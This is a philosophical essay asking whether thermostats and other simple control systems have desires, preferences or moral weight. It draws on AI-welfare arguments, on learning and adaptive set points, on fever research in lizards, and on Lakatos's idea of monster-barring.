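Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing computer programs have wellbeing. Their main example is the language agent, a program that is built around a large language model and keeps written records of its observations, goals and plans, which it consults when deciding what to do. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories of desire imply that the agent wanted to hold the party.

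They suggest that an agent could meet Heathwood's requirement of genuine attraction without emotion. An agent might be genuinely attracted to an action if it reaches that action by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. Actions driven by addiction or rote habit would fail this test because they bypass such reasoning. The Smallville agent could pass, whereas on Mogensen's account a program with no body to monitor might well have no attitudinal desires.

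Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also reject the idea that desires count only if their owner is conscious. They imagine a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, and then give it a single unchanging experience of a white visual field. It would be strange if that experience made its fulfilled desires start to count. Adding a constant mild pleasure seems to make no difference either. They add that a person whose desires come true during a dreamless sleep can wake up and truly say that their life has improved.

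In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit replies that the white field and the constant pleasure make no difference because they are unconnected to the being's desires. He thinks that if the being instead felt satisfaction whenever it achieved its aims, we would judge that achieving them benefited it. That seems right, but it would also be true if the satisfaction were itself the benefit. To show that consciousness makes *other* goods count, Veit needs a case in which a desire is fulfilled without its owner feeling anything about it. A sleeping person is such a case, and Veit accepts that the sleeper can benefit because the desires belong to someone capable of experience.

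Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account gives several possible reasons to exclude a thermostat, though not all of them work. They note that some theories might grant beliefs even to a thermometer, and they cite Dennett's answer that we should attribute beliefs to a system only if doing so explains it better than treating it as an artefact does. A thermostat fails this test, though Dennett is willing elsewhere to grant it some minimal beliefs. It also shows no genuine attraction, because it doesn't reason towards anything.

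The thermostat also meets another of their conditions. To exclude fictional characters and corporations, they suggest that a thing has no mental states of its own if someone else's thoughts about its behaviour explain everything it does. A marionette, for example, raises its arm because the puppeteer intends it to. But a thermostat can turn on the heat at three in the morning while the person who set it is asleep, and that person may never have thought about it switching on then. By this test, the thermostat has a better claim to mental states of its own than a puppet or a company does.

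They also offer a rule of thumb for readers who think the purpose of ethics is to help agents with different aims live together. If something has goals that strategically conflict with ours, and political institutions could reduce the conflict, we should provisionally treat it as having wellbeing. A heater set to 22 °C and an air conditioner set to 18 °C will work against each other in the same room. But neither device anticipates what the other will do, and neither could keep an agreement, so institutions couldn't settle their conflict.

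### Levels of agency

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that certain kinds of agency are enough for moral status, even without consciousness. It first distinguishes several meanings of "agent". The table applies each meaning to the thermostat, but only the verdict in the first row comes from the paper.

| Kind of agent | What it must do | Is a thermostat one? |
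|---|---|---|
| Anything that senses and responds | Detect its surroundings and act on them | Yes |
| Goal-pursuing learner | Learn and pursue goals, as a simple program that learns tic-tac-toe does | No, because it doesn't learn |
| Intentional agent | Set and pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions | Depends on what counts as a belief or desire |
| Reflective agent | Also endorse or reject its own beliefs, desires and intentions | No |
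| Rational agent | Also judge whether these are justified, and adopt principles | No |

Long and colleagues acknowledge that some people may think sensing and responding, or learning to play tic-tac-toe, is enough for moral status. They say this view is worth considering but set it aside, since anyone who holds it probably already accepts that AI systems deserve moral consideration. Their own argument starts with intentional agency. They find it plausible that fulfilling someone's desires makes their life go better whether or not they experience the fulfilment, which would also explain how events after a person's death could harm them.

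Requiring intentional agency does not clearly exclude the thermostat. Roughly, an intentional agent has mental states that represent what is the case, what ought to be the case and what to do, and these work together in the right way to turn perception into behaviour. The thermostat's coil and lever fit Smith's descriptions of a belief and a desire fairly well, and its contacts determine what the heater does. Only the requirements that the states be "mental" and work together "in the right way" exclude the thermostat, and a theory of desire would have to explain what those requirements mean.

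Requiring reflective agency for moral status would clearly exclude the thermostat, because a thermostat can't endorse or reject its set point. But anyone who set this requirement would have to deny moral status to many animals or show that they reflect too. Long and colleagues think many animals have a limited form of this ability.

### A very small weight

By contrast, Tomasik (2014) argues in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* that simple systems count morally, but only a little. He is an unusual sentientist because he thinks sentience comes in degrees and even very simple systems can have traces of it.

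In his view, "conscious" is a category we impose on physical processes, like "table" or "face". People see faces most readily in other people, but they can also see one in two spots and a line on a rock. Similarly, a process can resemble a human mind in many ways or only a few. He thinks a system with a few of the relevant features has a little sentience, and that no single step in building a mind adds everything of moral importance.

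Most of Tomasik's paper concerns programs that learn from rewards, but he doesn't think a system must learn to matter. He finds it plausible to care about goal-directed systems that follow fixed rules, including simple thermostats, because they still seem to have preferences and things can still be better or worse for them. He recognises that this reasoning has no obvious stopping point, since a protein folds in a way that minimises its energy, which also looks like pursuing a goal. He answers that the moral weight of such things can be "exceedingly minuscule".

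Tomasik gives no figure for a thermostat. The closest he comes is a guess that a fruit fly matters thousands of times more than one of these learning programs does each time the program updates itself, and he says that he made this number up. The following sum is therefore purely illustrative. Suppose that one thermostat has a million-millionth of the moral weight of one person. A billion thermostats then have

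1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = 1/1,000

of a person's weight. If that were right, no household would need to change how it uses its heating. But the result depends entirely on the assumed weight.

| Assumed weight of one thermostat | Weight of a billion thermostats |
|---|---|
| A millionth of a person | 1,000 people |
| A billionth of a person | 1 person |
| A million-millionth of a person | A thousandth of a person |
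| A thousand-million-millionth of a person | A millionth of a person |
| Zero | Nothing |

No observation favours one row over another. The thermostat's engineering is the same in all of them, and people's intuitions are not precise enough to distinguish a billionth from a million-millionth. Someone might choose a very small weight because it makes the thermostats' total negligible, but then the weight can't be a reason to think the total is negligible.

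Choosing a tiny weight for thermostats also does not by itself prevent even simpler and far more numerous things from outweighing people. Suppose that a folded protein has a millionth of a thermostat's weight, or 10⁻¹⁸ of a person's. Then 10²¹ proteins would have the weight of 1,000 people, and a single human body contains more proteins than that. To avoid concluding that a person matters much less than their own proteins, Tomasik would have to make the weight of a protein smaller still, but he would then be choosing the number to get the answer he wanted.

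Tomasik also has an argument for people who think that a thing is either sentient or not. They can't be certain that simple systems aren't sentient, so they should multiply the weight these systems would have if sentient by the probability that they are. A one in a million-million chance that a thermostat matters as much as a person gives the same expected weight as before. The risk is different, however, because if thermostats are all alike, probably none of them matters, but there is a minute chance that a billion of them matter as much as a billion people.

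### The case for zero

Tomasik's comparison with tables can also support the opposite conclusion. A tree stump may be a table to some degree, but a drop of water isn't one at all. As with Dennett's scale of believers, a category without a sharp boundary can still exclude some things, so a thermostat may have no sentience even if sentience comes in degrees.

Veit points out that we can judge how healthy a plant is without supposing that the plant has welfare. In his view, health, knowledge and fulfilled desires matter to a being's welfare only if they belong to a conscious subject. A thermostat might succeed or fail at keeping a room warm, but if there is no subject, its success doesn't benefit anyone, even slightly.

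Veit also distinguishes a welfare of zero from having no welfare at all. He imagines that scientists copy a human being, keep the copy frozen and destroy it five years later without ever waking it. Because the copy could have been conscious, he counts it as a welfare subject whose welfare was zero. On his view, a thermostat has no level of welfare, not even zero, so even a billion thermostats would have no welfare to add up.

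People who think that unconscious desires can count need a different argument for giving a thermostat zero moral weight, and Mogensen's requirement of emotion provides one. If only desires that involve positive affect contribute to welfare, and a thermostat has no affect, then it does not benefit when the room warms up. None of these premises is about consciousness. The argument does require denying that the bending coil is a rudimentary affective state, but this is more plausible than denying that it is a rudimentary behavioural desire.

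Tomasik could reply that nobody should be completely certain of any of this. Even if he is right, that affects how we should act when we are unsure, not how much thermostats matter. Someone can believe that a thermostat's actual weight is zero and still give it a tiny expected weight, just as someone can expect a lottery ticket to be worthless while admitting that it might win. But being uncertain doesn't commit anyone to a particular probability, so the size of the expected weight is still open.

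### Turning the dial

Anyone who gives a thermostat some moral weight must say what would be good for it. Suppose the room is at 16 °C and the set point is 20 °C. Someone could close the gap by heating the room to 20 °C or by turning the dial down to 16 °C. If the thermostat's welfare consists in having its desire fulfilled, would both actions benefit it?

If all that matters is that the thermostat has whatever it wants at the time, turning the dial down to match the room would be better than heating the room, because it works immediately. In the first example of a heated room, with the window shut, warming the room from 16 °C to the bottom of the band at 19.5 °C would take about two hours. An occupant could even let the house freeze and still satisfy the thermostat's desire by turning the dial down each time the room cooled.

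This seems wrong, and desire theorists face the same difficulty with people. Derek Parfit imagined being offered an injection every morning of a harmless addictive drug that causes neither pleasure nor pain. Anyone who accepted would have a strong new desire each day and could fulfil it, but their life would not seem to go any better. Creating desires in order to fulfil them doesn't seem to benefit anyone.

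A theorist could instead count only the desire the thermostat had before anyone intervened. Heating the room fulfils that desire, whereas turning the dial gets rid of it. Similarly, Anscombe's shopper would not have finished his shopping if he had crossed out everything on his list that wasn't in his basket. But people don't always want their present desires to be fulfilled after they lose them. Someone who plans to have a sandwich at three o'clock usually wants it only if they will still be hungry, whereas a parent who wants their child to be safe wants this whether or not they will still care. A set point of 20 °C could be a desire of either sort. The thermostat doesn't resist a change of target, which may suggest that its set point is more like the desire for a sandwich, but it has no means of resisting.

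Some desire theorists say that the good thing is the object of the desire, here a room at 20 °C, while others say that it is the combination of wanting 20 °C and having it. Mogensen doubts that these views really differ. Neither settles where to set the dial, because the thermostat would want 16 °C if someone turned the dial to that temperature.

Another approach is to count only the desires that someone would have if they knew all the relevant facts. This excludes a desire for cherry pie in someone who doesn't know they are allergic to cherries. It doesn't help with the thermostat, because nothing about the device determines whether a fully informed version of it would want 20 °C or 16 °C.

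The choice between heating the room and changing the desire is easier when a person is in the cold room. If someone gave her a pill that made her want the room to be at 16 °C, she would still shiver, and she might object to others changing her desires without asking. Her body and her other desires give us reasons to prefer heating the room. The thermostat has no other desires, and neither temperature harms it. On Mogensen's account, neither heating the room nor turning the dial would benefit the thermostat, because it has no attitudinal desire before or after the change.

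Even a theorist who settled the question of the dial still would not know whether a thermostat's existence is good or bad for it overall. Tomasik raises this problem for programs that receive a numerical reward at each of T steps. If a programmer adds the same amount, c, to every reward, the total rises by T × c whatever the program does, so the best course of action stays the same. The program therefore behaves identically, even if every reward has changed from negative to positive.

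Suppose a room is outside its thermostat's chosen temperature range for two hours a day. We could score each of those hours as −1 and each of the other 22 as 0, for a total of −2. Or we could score the bad hours as 0 and the others as 1, for a total of 22. Both scores fit the same switching behavior, but under the first, each new thermostat makes the world slightly worse, and under the second, slightly better. Tomasik suggests that a bad experience may be one a being tries to avoid, and a good experience one it seeks, but he notes that seeking one thing is often the same as avoiding another. A thermostat that seeks 20 °C would be the same device as one that avoids every other temperature.

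## Fixed and adaptive targets

People's wants change with hunger, illness and argument, but a thermostat set to 20 °C keeps that target until someone changes it. This difference might be a reason to deny that the target is a preference.

This idea fails to distinguish changes of means from changes of end. A woman who wants her room at 20 °C changes her means if she lights a stove when the furnace fails, and changes her end if she decides that 18 °C is warm enough. A machine can make either change without the other. A programmable thermostat that lowers its target to 16 °C at night changes its end but uses the same contacts and furnace, while some learning thermostats change only their means.

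### Learning new means

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces learning by trial and error with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70 °F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Heating a cold room brings more reward than heating a warm one, so over many trials the thermostat might learn to turn the heater on below 70 °F and off otherwise. An ordinary thermostat is built to follow almost the same rule.

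*EcoNet* (2025) describes a more elaborate simulated thermostat that starts with no information about how the house warms and cools. The simulation repeats the same 24 hours of input every day. By day 40, the thermostat keeps the room as close to the target as a version that had the right model of the house from the start. Both thermostats learn how to reach a temperature that somebody else chose.

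*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents by changes of this kind. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their example of something that does adapt is a mouse on ice, with a square to its left and another to its right. It goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. By choosing right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

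0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and by choosing left, 0.30. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way three times out of four, these figures would swap, and a mouse that knew this would choose left.

Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still closes its contacts when the room is cold, which now makes the room colder, so by their definition it is not an agent.

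This result bears on the dispute about whether the thermostat has a goal or only a switching rule. The two accounts predict the same behavior only as long as the heater warms the room. If the heater cools the room instead, a thermostat with a goal would be expected to start opening its contacts in the cold, while one that only follows a rule would keep closing them, as it in fact does. A defender of the goal account could say that the thermostat falsely believes closing the contacts will warm the room, but no evidence could remove that belief.

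Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change to the heater. They therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they count the process of training a program by reward as an agent, but generally not the trained program, whose policy no longer changes. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever creates them. That may be true, but the thermostat's designers do all the adapting, so the goal could be entirely theirs.

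### Ashby's homeostat

A machine can also find new means to an end without remembering what worked before. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built one in 1948 and called it the homeostat. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The position of each magnet controlled an electric current, which ran through coils beside all four magnets and pushed them. The magnets either settled near the middle of their range or drove one another to the ends of it, depending on the strength and direction of the connections between the units.

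Ashby wanted to imitate the way an animal keeps vital variables, such as its body temperature, within the limits it can survive. In the homeostat, the positions of the magnets stood for these variables. When a magnet swung too far, a relay moved a stepping switch to the next of its 25 positions, which gave that unit's connections new values that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. If the magnet was still out of range a few seconds later, the switch moved again. Once the magnets settled, the switching stopped. The machine had four such switches, which gave it 25⁴, or 390,625, possible arrangements. If Ashby reversed a connection or fastened two magnets together, the homeostat would try new arrangements until it reached one that was stable under the new conditions, an ability he called ultrastability.

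A thermostat with a very small version of this mechanism would pass Kenton and colleagues' test. Suppose a selector determines whether the contacts close when the room is cold or when it is hot, and the selector flips whenever the room goes below 15 °C or above 25 °C. On a hot day, someone replaces the heater with a cooler. At first the thermostat leaves the cooler off as the room warms. At 25 °C the selector flips, the contacts close, and the thermostat then holds the room near 20 °C by cooling it. It has changed its policy because its actions now have different effects, and this required only one extra relay and a switch. The set point and the two limits have not changed.

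### What can change the end

An ordinary thermostat has a fixed target because nothing in its own operation changes the setting. A programmable thermostat has a scheduled target, which a clock changes whether or not anyone is at home.

One control loop can also set the target of another. Powers thought people and animals work this way throughout, with higher control systems acting by setting the targets of lower ones. A driver keeping her car in its lane continually needs new positions for the steering wheel, and each requires new arm positions.

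Suppose an outer loop tries to keep an occupant's skin at 33 °C by adjusting the thermostat in her room. Every so often it measures her skin and applies the rule

new set point = old set point + (33 − skin temperature)

Each extra degree in the room warms her skin by half a degree, and the room reaches each new set point before the next check. One cold evening, the room is at 20 °C and her skin has fallen to 31 °C.

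| Check | Skin | Outer loop's target | Room's set point, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 °C | 33 °C | 20 → 22 °C |
| 2 | 32 °C | 33 °C | 22 → 23 °C |
| 3 | 32.5 °C | 33 °C | 23 → 23.5 °C |
| 4 | 32.75 °C | 33 °C | 23.5 → 23.75 °C |

The set point approaches 24 °C, the room temperature at which her skin would be at 33 °C. If we treat the two loops as one system, its target for the room is adaptive, because the system's own operation changes it. If we consider only the box on the wall, something outside it has changed the setting, as when a person turns the dial. The target for her skin stays at 33 °C on either description.

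Some thermostats learn their targets. The Nest, which went on sale in 2011, records when people turn it up or down and builds a schedule from their choices. A simpler version might move its set point halfway towards each temperature the occupant chooses. If she keeps choosing 22 °C, a set point of 20 °C rises to 21, then 21.5, then 21.75. The rule that the set point should match her choices stays the same.

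Chris Argyris, who studied how organisations learn, used the thermostat to illustrate a more demanding kind of change. His 1991 essay "Teaching Smart People How to Learn" describes a thermostat that turns on the heat below 68 °F as engaging in single-loop learning. A thermostat engaged in double-loop learning could ask why it was set to 68 °F and consider whether another temperature would heat the room more economically. It could then revise its target for reasons, which no ordinary thermostat can do. But the reasons Argyris describes concern how best to heat the room, not whether to heat it.

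| Kind of target | What changes it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing in the device's own operation | The set point |
| Scheduled | A clock | The timetable |
| Set by a higher loop | An error in another variable | The higher loop's target |
| Reorganised | A search that starts when a vital variable leaves its limits | The limits |
| Learned | A record of past choices or results | The rule for learning |
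| Revised for reasons | A judgement that another target would be better | Whatever purpose the judgement appeals to |

The homeostat fits the fourth row only loosely, because its search changes the connections between the magnets. A larger machine's search could also vary its lower set points. Powers proposed something like this for living things. In his account, when certain inherited variables stay away from their proper values for too long, the nervous system's control loops reorganise at random until the error falls.

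### Fever and overheating

Living bodies provide the best-known case of a target that moves. Oxford University Press's *Thermoregulatory Control, Fever, and Behavioral Fever*, a supplement to a physiology textbook, compares the start of a fever to someone resetting a thermostat. Molecules called pyrogens, many of them from the walls of bacteria, trigger events that raise the body's set point. A patient at 37 °C is then too cold by the new standard, so she shivers and less blood flows to her skin. When the set point drops back to normal, she is too hot, so she sweats and flushes.

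In overheating, unlike fever, the body's target temperature stays the same. A runner who reaches 39 °C on a hot day sweats heavily because her body is failing to stay at its target. A patient whose temperature is rising toward a fever of 39 °C shivers at 38 °C because the target has gone up. The body's response therefore distinguishes the two conditions when a temperature reading alone can't. In a house, fever corresponds to turning up the dial, and overheating to a heatwave in which the room passes 30 °C with the heater off.

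*Fever in the Lizard Dipsosaurus dorsalis* (Vaughn, Bernheim and Kluger, 1974) investigated whether an animal that controls its temperature mainly by moving could have a fever. In a chamber that is warm at one end and cool at the other, a healthy desert iguana keeps its body close to 38.5 °C. The researchers also used a chamber with no comfortable place, where one end was at 50 °C, hot enough to kill the lizard, and the other was at room temperature. The lizard shuttled between them, and the body temperatures at which it turned back gave its high and low set points. It changed direction at these two limits much as a thermostat switches on and off.

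Iguanas injected with dead *Aeromonas hydrophila* bacteria moved towards warmth, and their temperature rose by about 2 °C, according to a summary in *Shrimp (Penaeus vannamei) survive white spot syndrome virus infection by behavioral fever*. *Fever and antipyresis in the lizard Dipsosaurus dorsalis* reports a similar result from an artificial desert that was 12 °C at night and 30 to 55 °C by day, depending on the spot. Nine lizards warmed by 2.7 °C on the day of the injection. The next day they averaged 41.6 °C, 4.2 °C higher than on the control day.

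In *Fever and survival* (1975), Kluger, Ringler and Anver then tested whether the extra warmth helps. They infected iguanas with live bacteria and kept them at 34, 36, 38 (the neutral temperature), 40 or 42 °C. Significantly more iguanas survived at the higher temperatures.

This design separates the effect of warmth from other differences between the lizards. If infected lizards could choose where to go, the sickest might be too weak to reach the heat, and their deaths would make warmth look more useful than it is. The same doubt applies to two other experiments by Kluger, described by PBS, the American broadcaster. In one, 12 of 13 infected iguanas sought the heat of sunlamps and survived, while the other died. In the second, 12 infected iguanas received a drug against fever. Five developed no fever and died, and the seven that became feverish anyway survived.

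Bernheim, Bodel and colleagues (1978), in *Effects of fever on host defense mechanisms after infection in the lizard*, looked for the reason. Six to twelve hours after infection, lizards at 41 °C had between a tenth and a hundredth as many bacteria in their tissues as lizards at 35 or 38 °C, and the researchers couldn't grow any bacteria from their blood. White blood cells also reached the injection site early and in large numbers only in the lizards at 41 °C. The researchers found no evidence that such small temperature differences affected how fast the bacteria grew outside the body, which suggests that warmth mainly helps the lizard's own defences.

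Not every reptile does this. In *Conserving diggers*, a physiologist recalls that his group couldn't reproduce Kluger's results in African lizards, snakes or tortoises. The group then noticed that all of Kluger's lizard species were iguanids, which tend to bask until they are about as warm as a mammal. *When cold-bloods heat up* (Giacometti, Servino and colleagues, 2026) combines 47 studies of 49 amphibian and reptile species. It reports that behavioural fever is widespread but depends on the circumstances, and is strongest in species from places where the temperature varies a lot.

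The 1974 study indicates that an iguana's target temperature rises during infection. The 1975 study shows that warmth helps an infected iguana, but it doesn't test the target, because the researchers controlled the temperature themselves. Together, the studies suggest why natural selection would preserve a target that rises in this way.

They don't suggest that an adaptive target is more of a preference than a fixed one. An engineer could connect a thermostat to a damp sensor that raises the set point by 2 °C whenever mould is likely to grow. Pyrogens raise the iguana's set point in roughly the same way. The change is useful and comes from the system's own operation, but few people would think the damp sensor had given the thermostat a preference.

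### Targets that drift, and bodies without a single target

A body's target can also change without a fever. In his 1990 book *Rheostasis*, Nicholas Mrosovsky collected cases in which an animal defends some level at every moment while the level itself shifts over time. For example, a jungle fowl hen sitting on eggs eats little and steadily loses weight, even with food beside the nest. If someone takes her food away for several days, her weight falls below the usual curve. When the food comes back, she eats more, but only until her weight is back on the curve. Her body is therefore defending a target weight that falls from day to day.

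In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer proposed a more radical idea, allostasis, or stability through change. Blood pressure falls in deep sleep and rises with alarm or effort, and they argued that a healthy body has no reason to hold it constant. In their view, the brain predicts what the body will need and adjusts many variables in advance. Critics such as the physiologist Roger Carpenter argue that homeostasis doesn't need replacing, because control theory already allows for movable targets and anticipation. A heating system that starts at six to have the house warm by seven fits either description.

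Some specialists in body temperature have recommended abandoning the idea of a set point. In their 2025 review, *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology*, Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues would keep the idea but change what it refers to. In their view, shivering, sweating and the other responses that regulate temperature in mammals and birds each have their own threshold. These responses work to bring the body into balance, so that it neither gains nor loses heat, rather than to reach a target temperature. They say that this differs from setting a domestic air conditioner to a fixed temperature.

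A body could keep its temperature stable without having a single target. Suppose, using invented numbers, that shivering begins below 36.5 °C and adds 200 watts for every degree below that, while sweating begins above 37.2 °C and removes 400 watts for every degree above that. In a cold wind that takes away 100 watts more than the resting body produces, the body settles at 36.0 °C, where shivering makes up the difference. During exercise that leaves 200 watts of excess heat, it settles at 37.7 °C, where sweating removes the excess. Nothing in this body corresponds to 37 °C, although someone who averaged its temperature over a week might well conclude that 37 °C was its set point. A house with a heater that comes on below 19 °C and an air conditioner that comes on above 24 °C would also have no single target.

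This account also fits fever, if infection raises the thresholds together. But it is a problem for the view that an animal has preferences because it has a movable target. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the animal may have several thresholds rather than a single target that moves. A household thermostat that controls only a heater comes closer to having one target than a mammal does.

### When the target determines the reward

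Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, connect set points with learning. Theories of learning by reward usually take the reward as given, and theories of homeostasis rarely explain how an animal learns complicated ways of meeting its needs. Keramati and Gutkin derive the reward from the set point. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the variables the body regulates, such as temperature and blood sugar, and let h₁\*, h₂\* and so on be their set points. The animal's drive, D, measures its distance from the ideal state:

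D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how the different gaps combine. The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it produces:

r = D(before) − D(after)

If temperature is the only variable and n = m = 1, the drive is the number of degrees from the target. Whether warming from 37 to 38 °C is good then depends on the target.

| Target | Distance at 37 °C | Distance at 38 °C | Reward for warming |
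|---|---|---|---|
| 37 °C (healthy) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 39 °C (feverish) | 2 | 1 | +1 |

So an animal that had learned to avoid a hot rock should find the same rock rewarding once it was infected.

Other values of n and m make the same change worth more to an animal in greater need. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the distance. Warming from three degrees below the target to two then brings a reward of 9 − 4 = 5, while warming the last degree brings only 1. An animal with these rewards therefore treats some deviations as worse than others, whereas an ordinary thermostat responds the same way however far the temperature is below its target.

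The theory also requires that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Suppose an animal at its target of 37 °C cools to 35 and warms up again, with rewards of −2 and +2. If both count equally, they add up to zero, the same as if the animal had stayed at 37 °C. If the later reward counts for only nine tenths as much, the total is −2 + 1.8 = −0.2, so staying warm is better. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with discounting of this kind, the behaviour that collects the most reward also minimises the discounted sum of deviations from the set point.

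Keramati and Gutkin apply their theory to an experiment on alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Every day for eight days, the experimenters gave animals a signal and then an injection of alcohol. The animals' temperature dropped significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over the following days. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals, which could respond to the signal by warming up or by doing nothing, also learned to warm up.

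The animals' temperature was high on that ninth day because they had changed how they pursued their target and had overshot it. In a fever, the target itself rises. Keramati and Gutkin's theory explains how an animal learns to reach its set points but takes the set points as given. Later work has kept this structure. For example, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses it to explain the appetite for salt.

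### Is adaptivity the mark of preference?

One could count a set point as a preference only if the system can learn how to reach it, or only if the system can change it. Either condition excludes the ordinary thermostat but admits many similar devices. The simulated thermostats that learn to hold a given temperature meet the first condition, and the Nest and the two-loop system meet the second. Dretske and Schroeder tie desire to learning, so they have reason to take a learning controller seriously. But a person who finds it absurd that a thermostat wants 20 °C will probably find it just as absurd after someone adds a cheap chip that gives it either ability.

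Adaptivity also seems unnecessary. Tomasik imagines an elderly woman whose brain can no longer learn from reward. She stops updating her estimates of what her actions will bring, but she still acts on the estimates she has already learned well. She could still be a friend and talk about her experiences, at least until her inability to adjust began to cause problems. It would be very strange to say that she no longer preferred tea to coffee.

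Real cases come close to this one. Tomasik points out that Parkinson's disease, which destroys cells that produce dopamine, impairs learning from reward. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, still enjoyed crosswords. Neither condition removes every kind of learning, and Molaison could still learn new skills with practice.

Kenton and colleagues could reply that Tomasik's woman would pass their test. They note that it is easy to tell a person that her actions now have different effects. If someone told her that the heating switch worked backwards, she could press it the other way, even if she had to be told again every morning. So the test may require only sensitivity to information about consequences, not lasting learning. This sensitivity is a better candidate than lasting learning for what distinguishes her from the thermostat,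 but it only requires that she can change how she pursues a goal, not that she can change the goal.

Tomasik suggests another difference. The woman's brain would presumably still have systems that mark what happens to her as good or bad, whereas a video game character that follows fixed rules has no obvious equivalent. If those systems are what matter, learning was only evidence of them.

He also points out that a program could learn to turn the heating on in the cold and the cooling on in the heat, and after its training might act just like a thermostat. Suppose a programmer then switches off its learning and copies the finished rule onto a second chip, which has never learned anything. The two chips are now identical. If only the trained chip has a preference, then preferences depend on the past. A theory that requires a present ability to learn implies that neither chip has a preference,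 and that the trained chip lost its preference when the programmer switched off the learning, even though it would have behaved the same way that evening with the learning left on.

The condition about ends has a further problem, because every adaptive target seems to depend on a fixed one. The two-loop system raises the room's set point from 20 °C to 22 °C only to bring skin back to 33 °C, so its new target for the room is a means to its target for skin. A designer could add a third loop to adjust the 33 °C, but that loop would also need a target. If only a changeable target can be a preference, the fixed target that all the others serve can't be one.

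That seems backwards for people. Someone may change her mind many times about where to live and what to eat, but always want to be free of severe pain. That wish is one of her clearest preferences, and the fact that it never changes doesn't make it any less of a preference.

The pattern probably has exceptions. Two loops could set each other's targets, with neither above the other, although the rules connecting them would be fixed. The hen's falling weight target serves her reproduction, but natural selection explains the fall, and she needs no internal loop that compares her reproductive success with a set point. These exceptions don't help the proposal, because two thermostats that endlessly reset each other would have changing targets with no fixed target above them and would still be poor candidates for having preferences.

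### What holding a set point shows

There is good evidence of negative feedback if a system keeps returning a variable to the same level against varied disturbances and uses a separate supply of energy to do so. Steadiness alone doesn't prove negative feedback. Mitchell and colleagues mention an Antarctic icefish whose body temperature varies less than that of large mammals because it lives in water that is always at the same temperature.

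An observer can test whether a system can change its means by swapping its heater for a cooler, and whether an iguana's target temperature can move by infecting the animal. Neither test shows whether the system cares about the outcome. Watching a system hold 20 °C when nothing disturbs it doesn't show any of these things.

A set point in a person's body can guide what the body does and still conflict with what the person prefers. A woman with a fever of 39 °C shivers when her bedroom cools, because her body is regulating its temperature to 39 °C. She may also want another blanket, which would help maintain that temperature. But she would rather be at 37 °C, so she takes an aspirin, which lowers the set point.

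## Whether excluding thermostats is principled or ad hoc

A theorist can exclude thermostats by requiring that a system have several means to its end, or that it learn, maintain itself or feel. A critic may suspect that the theorist started with the answer and chose a condition to fit it. The suspicion is sometimes fair, but the critic needs to show more than that thermostats prompted the condition.

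### Barring monsters

Mathematicians face the same temptation. In *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos imagines a class discussing the conjecture that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. As a proof, the teacher imagines a hollow polyhedron made of thin rubber, cuts out one face, stretches the rest flat, and takes the flat network apart triangle by triangle.

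A pupil called Alpha then describes a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hollow inside it. This solid has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the formula gives 4. Another pupil, Delta, replies that it is a "monster" and not a polyhedron. A classmate defines a polyhedron as a solid with polygonal faces, which includes the hollow cube. Delta answers that a polyhedron is really a surface, and that the hollow cube is two surfaces. Alpha asks whether Delta always meant this, and then joins two tetrahedra along an edge. They form one surface, but the formula gives 6 − 11 + 8 = 3.

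Lakatos calls Delta's method monster-barring. Downing (2019) describes a common criticism, that monster-barrers claim to be making the original definition more precise when they are giving a new one. The teacher in the dialogue, by contrast, admits that he is replacing a step in his proof when a pupil refutes it. He says that intellectual honesty prevents him from changing his position with a sentence that starts "I meant".

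Openly revising a claim doesn't guarantee that the new version is any good. The teacher's revised instruction is to remove the triangles in a way that keeps V − E + F the same, and a pupil "generously" agrees that doing this will keep V − E + F the same. Similarly, a theory of preference can't be refuted by counterexample, but is also unhelpful, if it requires a system's states to work together "in the right way" without explaining what that way is.

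But one restriction on polyhedra was worth making. According to *lakatos as dialectical realist* (2009), the polyhedra that satisfy the formula are those homeomorphic to a sphere, which means we could deform them into a sphere without tearing or joining anything. The hollow cube, the joined tetrahedra and a picture frame, which has a hole through the middle, all fail this condition. The condition also helps explain why the teacher's proof works for ordinary polyhedra, since a picture frame with one face missing won't stretch flat.

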